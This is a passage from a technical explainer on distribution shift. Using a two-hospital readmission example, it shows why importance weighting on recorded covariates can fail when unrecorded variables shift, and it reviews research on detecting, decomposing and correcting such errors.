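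To correct it, the analyst would need weights based on both variables:

$$
w^*(x,u) = \frac{q(x,u)}{p(x,u)} = w(x)\,\frac{q(u|x)}{p(u|x)}.
$$

| Patients | Age weight $w$ | Full weight $w^*$ | Difference $w^* - w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, with others | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Under 65, alone | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 65 or over, with others | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 65 or over, alone | 1.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

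With the full weights, the forecast is $0.4 \times 0.2 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 1.2 \times 30\% + 0.4 \times 0.8 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 4.8 \times 60\% = 39.6\%$, which is correct. An older patient who lives alone counts six times as much as one who lives with others, which raises the share of older patients living alone from 20% to 60%.

Each age weight is the average of the full weights in that age group at A. For older patients, this average is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 4.8 = 1.6$. The age weights therefore count patients who live with others too heavily and those who live alone too lightly. Huang proves more generally that the error in each weight equals that weight multiplied by the relative imbalance in $U$ that remains given $X$.

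The full weights are also more uneven, which reduces precision. By the approximation used earlier, 1,000 patients at A would give about as much precision as 368 unweighted ones, compared with 735 for the age weights. A noisier estimate of 39.6% is still far more useful to B than a precise estimate of 25.2%.

Assuming instead that the distribution of $X$ given $Y$ is the same in both populations does not help. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, give the example of demographic differences that affect both a radiological image and the diagnosis. If two hospitals serve different demographic groups, corrections based on either assumption fail. In our example, 67% of A's readmitted patients and 46% of its other patients are 65 or over. No mixture of these two groups could reach the 80% found in B, so no readmission rate for B is consistent with the alternative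 assumption.

### When adjusting makes the forecast worse

In the example so far, adjusting for age reduces the error, though a large error remains. If nobody at B lived alone, the adjustment would increase the error. B's actual rate would be $0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 20\% = 18\%$, so the unadjusted forecast of 21% would be 3 points too high, and the adjusted forecast of 25.2% would be 7.2 points too high.

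In the table below, the share of B's patients who live alone varies, but it is always the same in both age groups. Errors are the forecast minus the actual rate, in percentage points.

| Share living alone at B | Actual rate at B | Error without adjustment | Error after adjusting for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0% | +3.0 | +7.2 |
| 8.3% | 21.0% | 0.0 | +4.2 |
| 14.2% | 23.1% | −2.1 | +2.1 |
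| 20% | 25.2% | −4.2 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 39.6% | −18.6 | −14.4 |

B's older patients make A's unadjusted rate 4.2 points too low as a forecast for B. If living alone is also more common at B than at A, the errors from age and living arrangements add up, and adjusting for age removes one of them. If living alone is less common at B, the two errors partly or wholly cancel, and adjusting for age removes that offset. In that case, the adjustment makes the forecast worse if the remaining error is more than half as large as the age error, which happens here when fewer than 14.2% of B's patients live alone.

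Researchers who estimate treatment effects from non-experimental data have met the same problem. *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias* (Steiner and Kim, 2016) shows that, in a simple linear model, adjusting for an observed confounder does not necessarily reduce the bias if another confounder is unobserved. *Bias Amplification and Bias Unmasking* divides the bias into parts due to the unobserved confounder, the omission of observed covariates, and amplification. Amplification occurs when adjusting for a covariate increases the bias that the unobserved confounder causes. Even without amplification, the hospital forecast can go wrong if the adjustment removes an error that offset another.

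Huang is more optimistic, arguing that adjusting for some differences is usually better than adjusting for none. That seems a reasonable default, but it depends on whether the unrecorded differences move the readmission rate in the same direction as the recorded ones. If B serves a poor district where many old people live alone, both differences raise the rate, and adjusting for age brings the forecast closer to the truth. If B instead serves a prosperous retirement town where most old people live with a partner, the differences work in opposite directions, and adjusting for age alone could easily make the forecast worse. The analyst has to judge which case applies from what they know about the two areas.

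### The error as a covariance

The full weights also lead to a compact formula for the error in the adjusted average. By the weighting identity, the target's true average is $E_P[w^*Y]$, provided every combination of $x$ and $u$ in the target also occurs in the source. The adjusted forecast converges to $E_P[wY]$. Both sets of weights average one in the source, so $w^* - w$ averages zero, and

$$
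\begin{aligned}
E_Q[Y] - E_P[wY] &= E_P[(w^* - w)\,Y] \\
&= \mathrm{Cov}_P(w^* - w,\; Y) \\
&= \mathrm{corr}_P(w^* - w,\; Y)\times \mathrm{sd}_P(w^* - w)\times \mathrm{sd}_P(Y).
\end{aligned}
$$

In the hospital example, the standard deviation is 1.166 for $w^* - w$ and 0.407 for readmission, which is coded as 0 or 1. The correlation between the two variables is 0.303. The product of these three numbers is 0.144, or 14.4 percentage points.

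The standard deviation of $w^* - w$ measures how far the distribution of $U$ has shifted among cases with the same $x$. It is zero if $U$ has the same distribution given $X$ in both populations. The correlation between $w^* - w$ and the outcome is positive when the weights give too little weight to cases with high outcomes, as they do here, so the forecast is too low. Because $w^* - w$ averages zero within each age group, the higher readmission rate among older patients adds nothing to the covariance. The covariance comes only from the relation between living alone and readmission among patients of the same age.

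Huang derives this result for weighted trials, with the treatment effect in place of the outcome and both differences taken the other way round. The derivation needs no particular model of the outcome or of how people came to be in the trial. Huang also proves that the variance of the full weights is the sum of two parts:

$$
\mathrm{var}_P(w^*) = \mathrm{var}_P(w) + \mathrm{var}_P(w^* - w).
$$

Here this is $1.72 = 0.36 + 1.36$, so age explains 21% of the variation in the full weights.

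A high percentage is not a reliable sign that the adjustment is working. If nobody at B lives alone, the variances are $0.70 = 0.36 + 0.34$, so age explains 51% of the variation in the full weights, much more than before. Yet adjusting for age increases the error from 3 points to 7.2. We cannot tell from the variances whether the two errors have the same sign.

### Why a larger sample does not help

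Survey statisticians have a closely related formula for samples that nobody drew at random. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, considers a finite population of which a dataset records only a part. Let $R$ be 1 for the members whose outcome the dataset records and 0 for the rest, and let $f$ be the share it records. The average in the dataset is $E[RY]/E[R]$, with both expectations taken over the whole population. Its error is therefore

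$$
\bar y_{\text{recorded}} - \bar y_{\text{population}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)}{f} = \rho_{R,Y}\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma_Y ,
$$

where $\rho_{R,Y}$ is the correlation between being in the dataset and the outcome, and $\sigma_Y$ is the outcome's standard deviation in the population. The identity is exact and involves no assumptions beyond accurate records.

Both formulas multiply a correlation by the spread of the outcome and by a measure of uneven representation. In Meng's formula, that measure is the standard deviation of $R$ divided by its mean. The main difference is that Meng averages over the target and treats the source as part of it. His identity therefore suits polls and administrative records better than data from two separate hospitals.

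Meng's example shows that a very small correlation can undo most of the benefit of a large sample. Suppose 1% of American voters, about 2.3 million people, tell pollsters how they will vote, and half of all voters support Donald Trump. If 0.95% of his supporters and 1.05% of other voters respond, $\rho_{R,Y}$ is about −0.005. Trump's share among the respondents is then 47.5%, which is 2.5 points too low. A simple random sample of 400 people would be about as accurate. Meng estimates a correlation of roughly this size from a large online survey of the 2016 election.

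The usual 95% confidence interval from 2.3 million responses extends less than 0.1 points either side of the estimate, which is far too little to reach the true value. As the dataset grows, the interval narrows around the wrong value, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox. One explanation, quoted in the statistics blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), is that the error bars include only sampling error when they should reflect the total error.

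A dataset can cover half the population and still give a poor estimate, because the factor $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ in Meng's identity is still 1 at that coverage. With a correlation of 0.05, records on 115 million of 230 million voters give an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of 400. The same post describes a tempting argument that overlooks this, which is that a dataset covering 99% of the population must be nearly right, so a dataset must become more accurate as it approaches that size.

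Weighting can reduce the correlation, but uneven weights increase the middle factor of the identity, which becomes $\sqrt{(1-f+\mathrm{CV}^2)/f}$, where CV is the standard deviation of the weights in the sample divided by their mean. When $f$ is small, weights as uneven as our age weights increase this factor by 17%, so they must cut the correlation by about 14% to keep the error from growing. Weights based on the wrong variables may not reduce it that much, and Meng sees little hope of estimated weights bringing the correlation down to the level of a random sample.

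Hospital B's rate of 39.6% is about nine standard errors from the age-adjusted forecast if the analyst has 1,000 patients at hospital A, and about 90 if they have 100,000. More records of B's ages would not correct the forecast either, since they only improve the estimate of $q(x)$.

A very small sample would mislead the analyst less. With 50 patients, the forecast's 95% interval would extend about 14 points on either side and would contain B's rate roughly half the time. The forecast would be no better on average, but the analyst would know from the wide interval not to rely on it. Meng makes the same observation about surveys, where a wide margin of error gives some protection against a moderate bias.

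### What happens to a trained model

When an analyst uses a model trained at A to make predictions at B, the individual predictions are wrong. Given only a patient's age, the right prediction at B is 22% for a younger patient and 44% for an older one. A flexible model predicts 14% and 28%, with or without age weights.

If B arranged a follow-up call for every patient with a predicted risk above 30%, nobody would get one, although the older patients' actual risk averages 44%.

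Training with the full weights would raise the prediction for older patients from 28% to 44%, because these weights differ within the age group. If both hospitals recorded living arrangements, the analyst could add them to the model instead. A flexible model would then learn the four risks of 10%, 30%, 20% and 60%, which are correct at both hospitals without any weighting.

At B, the model still correctly ranks older patients above younger ones. A shift in $U$ can also make the ranking wrong. If every younger patient at B lived alone and no older patient did, the true rates would be 30% for younger patients and 20% for older ones, and the model would rank the age groups in the wrong order.

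Reddy and colleagues show how such a reversal can arise during training when the data come from several populations. In their simulation, the average of $U$ differs between populations, and $Y$ rises with $X$ within each one. A linear regression trained on $X$ alone, using the pooled data, predicts that $Y$ falls as $X$ rises, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Three methods designed to make models work in new populations behaved similarly. A regression on both $X$ and $U$ did not have this problem.

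Weighted validation will not reveal the error at B, because it also uses A's outcomes. It still estimates the hospital model's squared error at 0.185, but the actual figure at B is now 0.253, so the estimate is about a quarter too low. Roughly a third of the gap comes from the wrong predictions. The rest arises because readmission rates at B are closer to 50%, which makes individual readmissions harder to predict from age even with the right probabilities.

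## Can the data reveal that the adjustment has failed?

Labelled records from Hospital A and unlabelled ones from Hospital B cannot reveal that the adjustment has failed, because they are compatible with different readmission rates at B. If 20% of the patients in each age group at B live alone, as at A, B's readmission rate is 25.2%. If 60% do, the rate is 39.6%.

The analyst has the same data in both versions. A's records do not depend on what happens at B, and B's records contain only ages, with 80% of patients aged 65 or over. Any method that uses only these data must therefore give the same forecast in both versions. A forecast of 25.2% is right in the first version but 14.4 percentage points too low in the second. A forecast of 32.4%, halfway between the two rates, is off by 7.2 points in both, which is the smallest possible worst-case error.

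Such data can never contradict the covariate-shift assumption. If overlap holds, a hospital with B's age mix could have A's readmission rate at each age, whatever that mix is. Researchers who estimate treatment effects face the same limit. Aloui, Dong and colleagues (2025) note in *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders* that nobody can test for hidden confounders with observational data alone.

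*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for classifiers. Even if we know the source's full distribution and the target's distribution of $X$, we can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target only if our assumptions about the shift leave a single possible $q(y|x)$. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

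In their example, two rival assumptions fit the same data. In a simpler version, half of the source's patients have a disease, and a cough affects 80% of those with the disease and 20% of those without. In the target, 68% of patients have a cough. If the disease rates among patients with and without a cough are unchanged, 61% of the target's patients have the disease. If the cough rates among patients with and without the disease are unchanged, 80% do. A classifier that diagnoses everyone with the disease has an error rate of 39% in the first case and 20% in the second.

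### Impossibility results for domain adaptation

Machine-learning researchers call the task of adapting a model from a source to a target domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study it for yes-or-no outcomes. The learner, meaning any algorithm that produces a classifier, receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases. They consider three conditions:

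- Covariate shift holds.
- The covariates have similar distributions in the two populations, by a distance $d$ that compares how often pairs of classifiers from a given family disagree.
- Some classifier in the family does well in both populations. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest sum of source and target error that any of them achieves.

Covariate shift does not guarantee success when combined with only one of the other conditions, similar covariates or a good joint classifier. For any learner and any sample size, some labelling of the target gives the learner an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half. If the covariates need not be similar, this holds for thresholds on a single number, among other families of classifiers. If there need not be a good joint classifier, it holds for any family of limited complexity (finite VC dimension) when there are infinitely many possible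 covariate values.

Both proofs compare two worlds. The learner gets the same data in both, but each target case's outcome in one world is the opposite of its outcome in the other. The learner's error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so at least one must be 50% or more.

These theorems are often cited against covariate-shift methods in general, but they concern a lack of overlap. In the proofs, source and target cases lie at alternating points on a line and never share a covariate value, so the covariate-shift assumption holds trivially. The hospitals do have overlap, and the adjustment fails there because the covariate-shift assumption is false. When both conditions hold, importance weighting gives the right answer with enough data, though the amount needed may be very large. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even under very strong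 assumptions the required sample size grows without limit as the number of possible covariate values increases.

Two examples in the 2010 paper are closer to the hospital problem. In both, source cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their outcome is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. All target cases lie above 0.9. The model must predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, so the model predicts 0 for every target case. With weights, only the source cases above 0.9 count, so the model predicts 1 for every target case. The training data are the same in both examples, but weighting cuts the error from 100% to zero if the target outcomes are all 1 and raises it from zero to 100% if they are all 0.

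A classifier's error rates in the two populations differ by at most $d + \lambda$, so they are guaranteed to be close when both $d$ and $\lambda$ are small. The analyst can estimate $d$ from unlabelled data, but not $\lambda$, because it depends on the target's outcomes.

A method can remain valid in both worlds by giving vaguer answers. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, consider classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, which should include the right one for, say, 90% of the cases in each class. They prove that a rule without target labels can meet this requirement in two indistinguishable worlds only by returning needlessly large sets in one of them. Returning every label always meets the requirement but gives the user no information. Covariate shift, label shift (the same distribution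 of $X$ given $Y$) or a limit on how far the joint distribution can move would each rule out some of the possible worlds, but the analyst has to assume that one of these conditions holds.

### Why the usual checks miss it

Analysts routinely check an importance-weighted estimate, and these checks are useful for finding poor overlap or badly estimated weights. None of them distinguishes the two versions of Hospital B:

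| | 20% at B live alone | 60% at B live alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A's patients aged 65 or over, after weighting | 80% | 80% |
| Effective sample size, from 1,000 patients at A | 735 | 735 |
| Accuracy at B, estimated from the model's confidence | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Actual accuracy at B | 74.8% | 60.4% |
| Actual readmission rate at B | 25.2% | 39.6% |

A covariate balance check compares the weighted source with the target, and here the balance is perfect because the weights were built to achieve it. The share of A's weighted patients who live alone is still 20%, but B has no record to compare it with. The effective sample size measures how uneven the weights are, so it reflects the noise in the forecast but does not measure its bias.

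Two-sample tests check whether two sets of covariates could have come from the same distribution. Such a test would easily detect the difference in age between A and B, but the analyst already knows about that difference and has corrected for it. After weighting, the test would find no difference.

The test can also miss the problem from the start. Suppose half of B's patients were 65 or over, as at A, and 60% lived alone. Every weight would equal one and an input test would detect no shift, but B's rate would be 33%, compared with 21% at A. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a similar example, in which the features keep the same distribution while random errors corrupt the target's labels.

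### Estimating accuracy without target labels

Outcomes often arrive late; a bank, for example, may learn of a loan default only months after lending. Many researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled target cases. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) groups these methods by whether they use performance on an auxiliary task, the distance between datasets, agreement between several models, or a model's confidence.

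The Difference of Confidence method estimates the change in accuracy between source and target from the change in average confidence. The hospital model predicts a readmission risk below 50% for both age groups, so it classifies everyone as "not readmitted", with 86% confidence for younger patients and 72% for older ones. Its average confidence at A is 79%, which matches its accuracy there. At B the average is 74.8%, whether 20% or 60% of patients live alone, because the model's confidence depends only on age.

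Garg and colleagues propose a refinement called Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the model's source error rate, then uses the share of target cases below that threshold as the estimated target error. On image and language benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This success makes sense for shifts such as image corruption, which can lower a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. But living alone does not change a patient's age, so it cannot lower the confidence of a model that predicts from age. Garg and colleagues accept that their method must also fail on some shifts.

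The importance of the assumption is clearest in an experiment by Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. They estimated the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, there were more users with low activity. In another, a simulated fault in the data pipeline set the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero. The table gives the average error of each estimate:

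| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was almost exact when users' behaviour changed. After the fault, it was worse than assuming no change. Many users with a recorded activity of zero were still active and unlikely to leave, so $Y$ given the recorded $X$ had changed. Optimal transport matches target cases to source cases and assumes that outcomes stay the same when the features move. This assumption was roughly true of the fault but false of the change in behaviour. When both happened, neither method beat assuming no change. Leest and colleagues propose monitoring the pipeline itself, for example by recording which table joins failed, because this adds information that the feature values lack.

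Other recent methods also rely on assumptions about what the shift leaves unchanged. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) guarantees the accuracy of its transport estimate if the shift approximately preserves labels. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes its setting as covariate shift in which both populations have the same set of possible labels. A shared label set would not be enough on its own, since both hospitals have the same possible labels, "readmitted" and "not readmitted".

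*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares a detector's output with the distribution of labels in its training data. This comparison kept most estimation errors below 0.1 even when the detector's predictions became unreliable. For Hospital B, however, the training data would give a readmission rate of 21%, which is wrong in both versions.

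*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) introduces a more flexible assumption called sparse joint shift. The outcome and up to $m$ covariates may shift together, but the remaining covariates keep the same distribution given the outcome and the shifted covariates. If the remaining covariates differ enough between outcomes (formally, if certain distributions are linearly independent), the unlabelled target data identify the whole shift. On real datasets, a method based on this assumption reduced estimation error by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

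It cannot help an analyst who has only age. With $m = 1$, no other covariate remains to constrain the shift, so any shift is possible. With $m = 0$, the assumption reduces to label shift, which B's age mix contradicts, as the previous section showed. More covariates might help, but the analyst would still have to assume that most of them keep the same relation to the outcome.

### What a random sample of outcomes can show

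The most direct evidence comes from looking up readmissions for a random sample of B's patients. If B's rate is 39.6%, the rate among 100 such patients has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.396 \times 0.604/100}$, or about 4.9 percentage points. That is small enough to cast serious doubt on a forecast 14.4 points too low. With 200 patients, the standard error is about 3.5 points.

Suppose the analyst rejects the forecast of 25.2% when the sample differs from it significantly at the 5% level. Treating the forecast as exact, for simplicity, gives these chances of rejection:

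| Random labels from B | If B's rate is 39.6% | If B's rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 21% |
| 200 | 99% | 35% |
| 660 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

A pass with 100 labels is therefore good evidence against an error of 14 points but weak evidence against one of 5. It is better to report the confidence interval than a pass or fail. If 27 of the 100 patients were readmitted, the 95% interval would run from roughly 18% to 36%, and the analyst could not rule out a rate ten points above the forecast. A pass also applies only to the period of the sample, since the share of B's patients living alone may change later.

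The sample must be random because an unrecorded variable can otherwise affect who is in it. Suppose the analyst telephones B's patients to ask about readmissions, and those who live alone are half as likely to answer as the others. Then only 43% of the respondents live alone, and the respondents' readmission rate is 33.4%, compared with 39.6% for all of B's patients. If patients living alone were a sixth as likely to answer, the respondents' rate would be 25.2%, the same as the mistaken forecast, and calling more people would make this false agreement look more convincing.

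The first labels to arrive are risky for a similar reason. A readmission is known on the day it happens, but the analyst can count a patient as not readmitted only when follow-up ends. Unequal sampling is acceptable if the analyst sets the sampling probabilities, for example by oversampling younger patients and then weighting them down, as in survey sampling.

### Testing whether the outcome depends on the covariates in the same way

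The overall rate can match the forecast even when $Y$ given $X$ differs, because a higher risk among younger patients can offset a lower risk among older ones. The forecast would still be accurate, but individual predictions would not. To detect this, the analyst has to compare patients of the same age. A random sample of 100 from B would contain about 80 older patients, with an expected readmission rate of 44%, compared with 28% in A, a gap of nearly three standard errors. For the 20 or so younger patients, the expected gap is 8 points with a standard error of 9, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

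With many covariates, there are too many possible subgroups to check by hand. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) offers a test that searches them using labels from both populations. The null hypothesis is that no subgroup above a minimum size loses more performance than a chosen tolerance because $Y$ given $X$ changed. Failing to reject this hypothesis does not rule out changes in smaller subgroups, changes that reduce performance by no more than the tolerance, or changes that the sample was too small to detect.

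The test also checks only for worse predictions, not for any change. If nobody at B lived alone, the hospital model would classify B's patients more accurately than the weighted estimate predicts. The test should then pass, even though the readmission forecast would be 7.2 points too high.

A rejection also does not identify why $Y$ given $X$ differs. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) lists several possible reasons, including omitted predictors, different measurement errors and different definitions of the outcome. If B counts planned readmissions and A does not, the remedy is to change the definition, and data on living arrangements would not help.

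### Other outcomes and other hospitals

Even without readmission records from B, the analyst may have data on a related outcome from both hospitals. Suppose both record whether patients needed hospital transport to get home. At any age, 50% of patients who live alone need it, compared with 10% of the others. The rate at A is 18% in both age groups, so the age-adjusted forecast for B is also 18%. If 60% of B's patients live alone, the actual rate is 34%. The discrepancy would be a sign that age does not capture every relevant difference between the hospitals.

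This does not contradict the two-worlds argument, because the two versions of B have the same ages but different transport records. Transport records are less direct evidence than a sample of readmissions. B may offer transport more freely, which would cause a false alarm. Agreement is reassuring only if the variables that affect readmission would also affect transport.

Medical researchers use a similar check called a negative control, an outcome that the treatment could not have affected. An apparent effect on it points to bias. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (Demirel, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of COVID-19 vaccines that used negative controls to refine its choice of covariates. Demirel and colleagues compare observational studies with randomized trials and look for clues to the cause of bias in where the two disagree. If a hidden confounder is responsible,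 for instance, they expect the largest disagreement among patients for whom both the treatment and the outcome are hard to predict.

Labelled data from several sources provide another check. Suppose a third hospital, C, has readmission records and 40% of its patients live alone. Its readmission rate for older patients is 36%, against 28% at A. With 500 older patients from each hospital, that difference is 2.7 standard errors. The analyst would learn that the relationship between age and readmission risk varies between hospitals, and would have little reason to expect B to match A.

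Agreement between A and C would be weaker evidence, because both might be city teaching hospitals where few patients live alone, while B serves a remote district. The check is more informative if the labelled hospitals differ from one another at least as much as B might differ from them.

### Using the labels to correct the forecast

Once the analyst has a random sample from B, the sample's readmission rate can replace the age-adjusted forecast. With 100 labels this rate is noisy, but it is unbiased whatever the unobserved variable is. The age-adjusted forecast, based on 1,000 patients at A, has a standard error of only 1.6 points, but it is typically closer to the truth than the sample's rate only if its bias is below about 4 points. The analyst doesn't know the bias, and 100 labels are too few to detect one of that size reliably.

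The labels can instead correct the forecast. Let $\hat m(x)$ be the risk that A's model predicts, and let the labelled sample from B contain $n_L$ patients. The corrected estimate is

$$
\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n_Q}\sum_j \hat m(x'_j) + \frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{i} \bigl(y_i - \hat m(x_i)\bigr),
$$

where the first sum covers all of B's patients and the second covers the labelled ones. This looks like the doubly robust estimator, but the correction now uses outcomes from B instead of A. On average, it adds the missing 14.4 points to 25.2% and gives 39.6%.

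The correction is more precise than the sample alone when the model predicts well. Here it only lowers the standard error from 4.9 points to 4.8, because age explains very little about which patients return. A model that explained half the variation in B's outcomes would cut the standard error by about 30%, as much as doubling the number of labels would.

Sometimes B can release outcomes but not the matching ages, perhaps for privacy reasons. Aloui and colleagues study a comparable case, in which a randomized trial supplies outcomes without covariates. B's overall rate would be enough to correct the forecast, but not to determine the risk at each age. Risks of 22% and 44% for younger and older patients give an average of 39.6%, but so do risks of 38% and 40%.

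To correct individual predictions, the analyst needs labels linked to covariates, and 100 are too few to retrain a flexible model. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* warns that a model retrained on limited target data may fit random noise and become overconfident. A simple, safer correction is to raise every patient's log-odds of readmission by the same amount, chosen to match an overall rate of 39.6%. This changes the predicted risks from 14% and 28% to 24% and 43%, close to the true risks given age of 22% and 44%. The correction works well here because living alone raises the odds by similar amounts in both age groups, but the analyst could not have assumed this.

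Separate guarantees for each class require more labels. With ten classes, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 57 random labels per class to produce prediction sets that, with 95% confidence, include the right label in 90% of cases in every class. If a class has fewer labels, the procedure includes that class in every set. For a rare class that makes up 1% of the target's cases, the analyst would have to label about 5,700 random cases to expect 57 from it.

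## How much of real shifts do the recorded covariates account for?

An analyst who has outcomes from both populations can measure how much of the difference in outcomes the covariates account for. In the hospital example, the readmission rate is 21% at A and 39.6% at B, and age accounts for 4.2 percentage points of the 18.6-point difference. Researchers have made similar comparisons with census records, psychology experiments, welfare programmes and surveys. They often find that most of the difference remains after adjustment, but rarely establish what causes the remainder.

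### Splitting a drop in performance

A model may do worse in the target because the target contains more cases that are hard to predict, or because cases with the same covariates have different outcomes there. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates the two by holding the mix of covariates fixed while switching from the source's outcomes to the target's. The resulting change in the model's average loss is the conditional part of the drop, and the rest is the covariate part.

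This switch makes sense only at covariate values that occur in both populations. The method therefore uses a common distribution $C$, with density

$$
c(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},
$$

which is high where a value is frequent in both populations and zero where either population lacks it. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss at $x$ with the source's outcomes and with the target's. Then

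$$
\begin{aligned}
E_Q[\ell] - E_P[\ell] ={}& \bigl(E_C[R_P(X)] - E_P[R_P(X)]\bigr) && \text{(source covariates to common)}\\
&+ E_C[R_Q(X) - R_P(X)] && \text{(conditional part)}\\
&+ \bigl(E_Q[R_Q(X)] - E_C[R_Q(X)]\bigr) && \text{(common covariates to target)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

We can try this on the hospital model, which classifies every patient as "not readmitted", so its error rate equals the readmission rate. As before, 60% of B's patients live alone, and neither hospital records which patients live alone.

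| Ages | Outcomes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A's (50% are 65 or over) | A's | 21.00% |
| Common (68%) | A's | 23.56% |
| Common (68%) | B's | 37.02% |
| B's (80%) | B's | 39.60% |

The conditional part is $37.02 - 23.56 = 13.46$ points, or 72% of the drop in accuracy.

The percentage depends on the ages at which we compare the hospitals. The conditional part would be 12 points (65%) with A's ages and 14.4 points (77%) with B's, because the two hospitals differ more for older patients. None of these percentages is uniquely correct. Cai and colleagues tried other common distributions and their conclusions changed little, but a small difference between two such percentages is not meaningful.

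To estimate the split, the analyst trains a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, as for importance weighting. If the two samples are the same size, the analyst then weights each case in proportion to the probability that it came from the other sample. These probabilities cannot exceed one, so the extreme weights that make $q(x)/p(x)$ unstable do not arise. The method needs labelled target cases, but fewer than training a new model would.

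The conditional part can be large even when no model using the same covariates could recover the lost accuracy. At B, the best classifier that uses only age would still label everyone "not readmitted", since even the older patients' rate of 44% is below one half, so it would be no more accurate than A's model. The conditional part here comes entirely from outcomes becoming harder to predict from age. The conditional part can also be zero when $Y$ given $X$ has changed, since changes in different age groups can cancel.

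### Three shifts with known causes

Cai and colleagues first applied the method to shifts they created in 2018 US census data. The task was to predict whether a person had a job.

In the first test, they trained a model in West Virginia and used it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. They deliberately left education out of the covariates. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. In the other two tests, the target was the general population, but the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, or too many of them. The table gives each part of the drop in percentage points:

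| Test | Source covariates to common | Conditional part | Common covariates to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education omitted | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Trained only on people aged 25 or under | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Trained on too many people aged 25 or under | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

The method found the right cause each time. In the first test, the conditional part made up about three quarters of the drop, and its standard error was roughly one point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adding education and retraining the model in West Virginia raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any new training cases from Maryland.

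The two age shifts needed different remedies, even though both were covariate shifts. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the researchers had to add older people, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When older people were present but scarce, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. This gain is surprisingly large for random forests, given that weighting made the flexible model in the UK Biobank study slightly worse.

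The Maryland result is a test of the method. It doesn't show how much education matters to model transfer in practice, because the researchers chose two states that differ in education, and any analyst with census data would have had education as a covariate from the start.

### Shifts between places in tabular data

Most evidence on how often conditional shifts occur naturally comes from tabular data, which benchmarks long neglected. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that most earlier work on distribution shift concerned images and text, although banks and hospitals mostly use tabular data.

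*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same decomposition to five tabular datasets on income, health insurance, moving house, taxi trips and road accidents. It compares pairs of populations, mostly two states or two cities, and accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs. The conditional part made up more than half of the drop in 87% of these pairs, and more than 60% of the drop in 70% of them. The paper's introduction gives 80% instead of 87%.

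The researchers selected eight examples for closer study:

| Prediction task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Conditional part | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
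| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last two rows are the exceptions. In the insurance example, only time separates the two populations. The researchers constructed the final example by drawing 80% of the source from younger Californians and 80% of the target from older ones. They think this shift has no conditional part because unrecorded economic conditions are much the same for people in one state.

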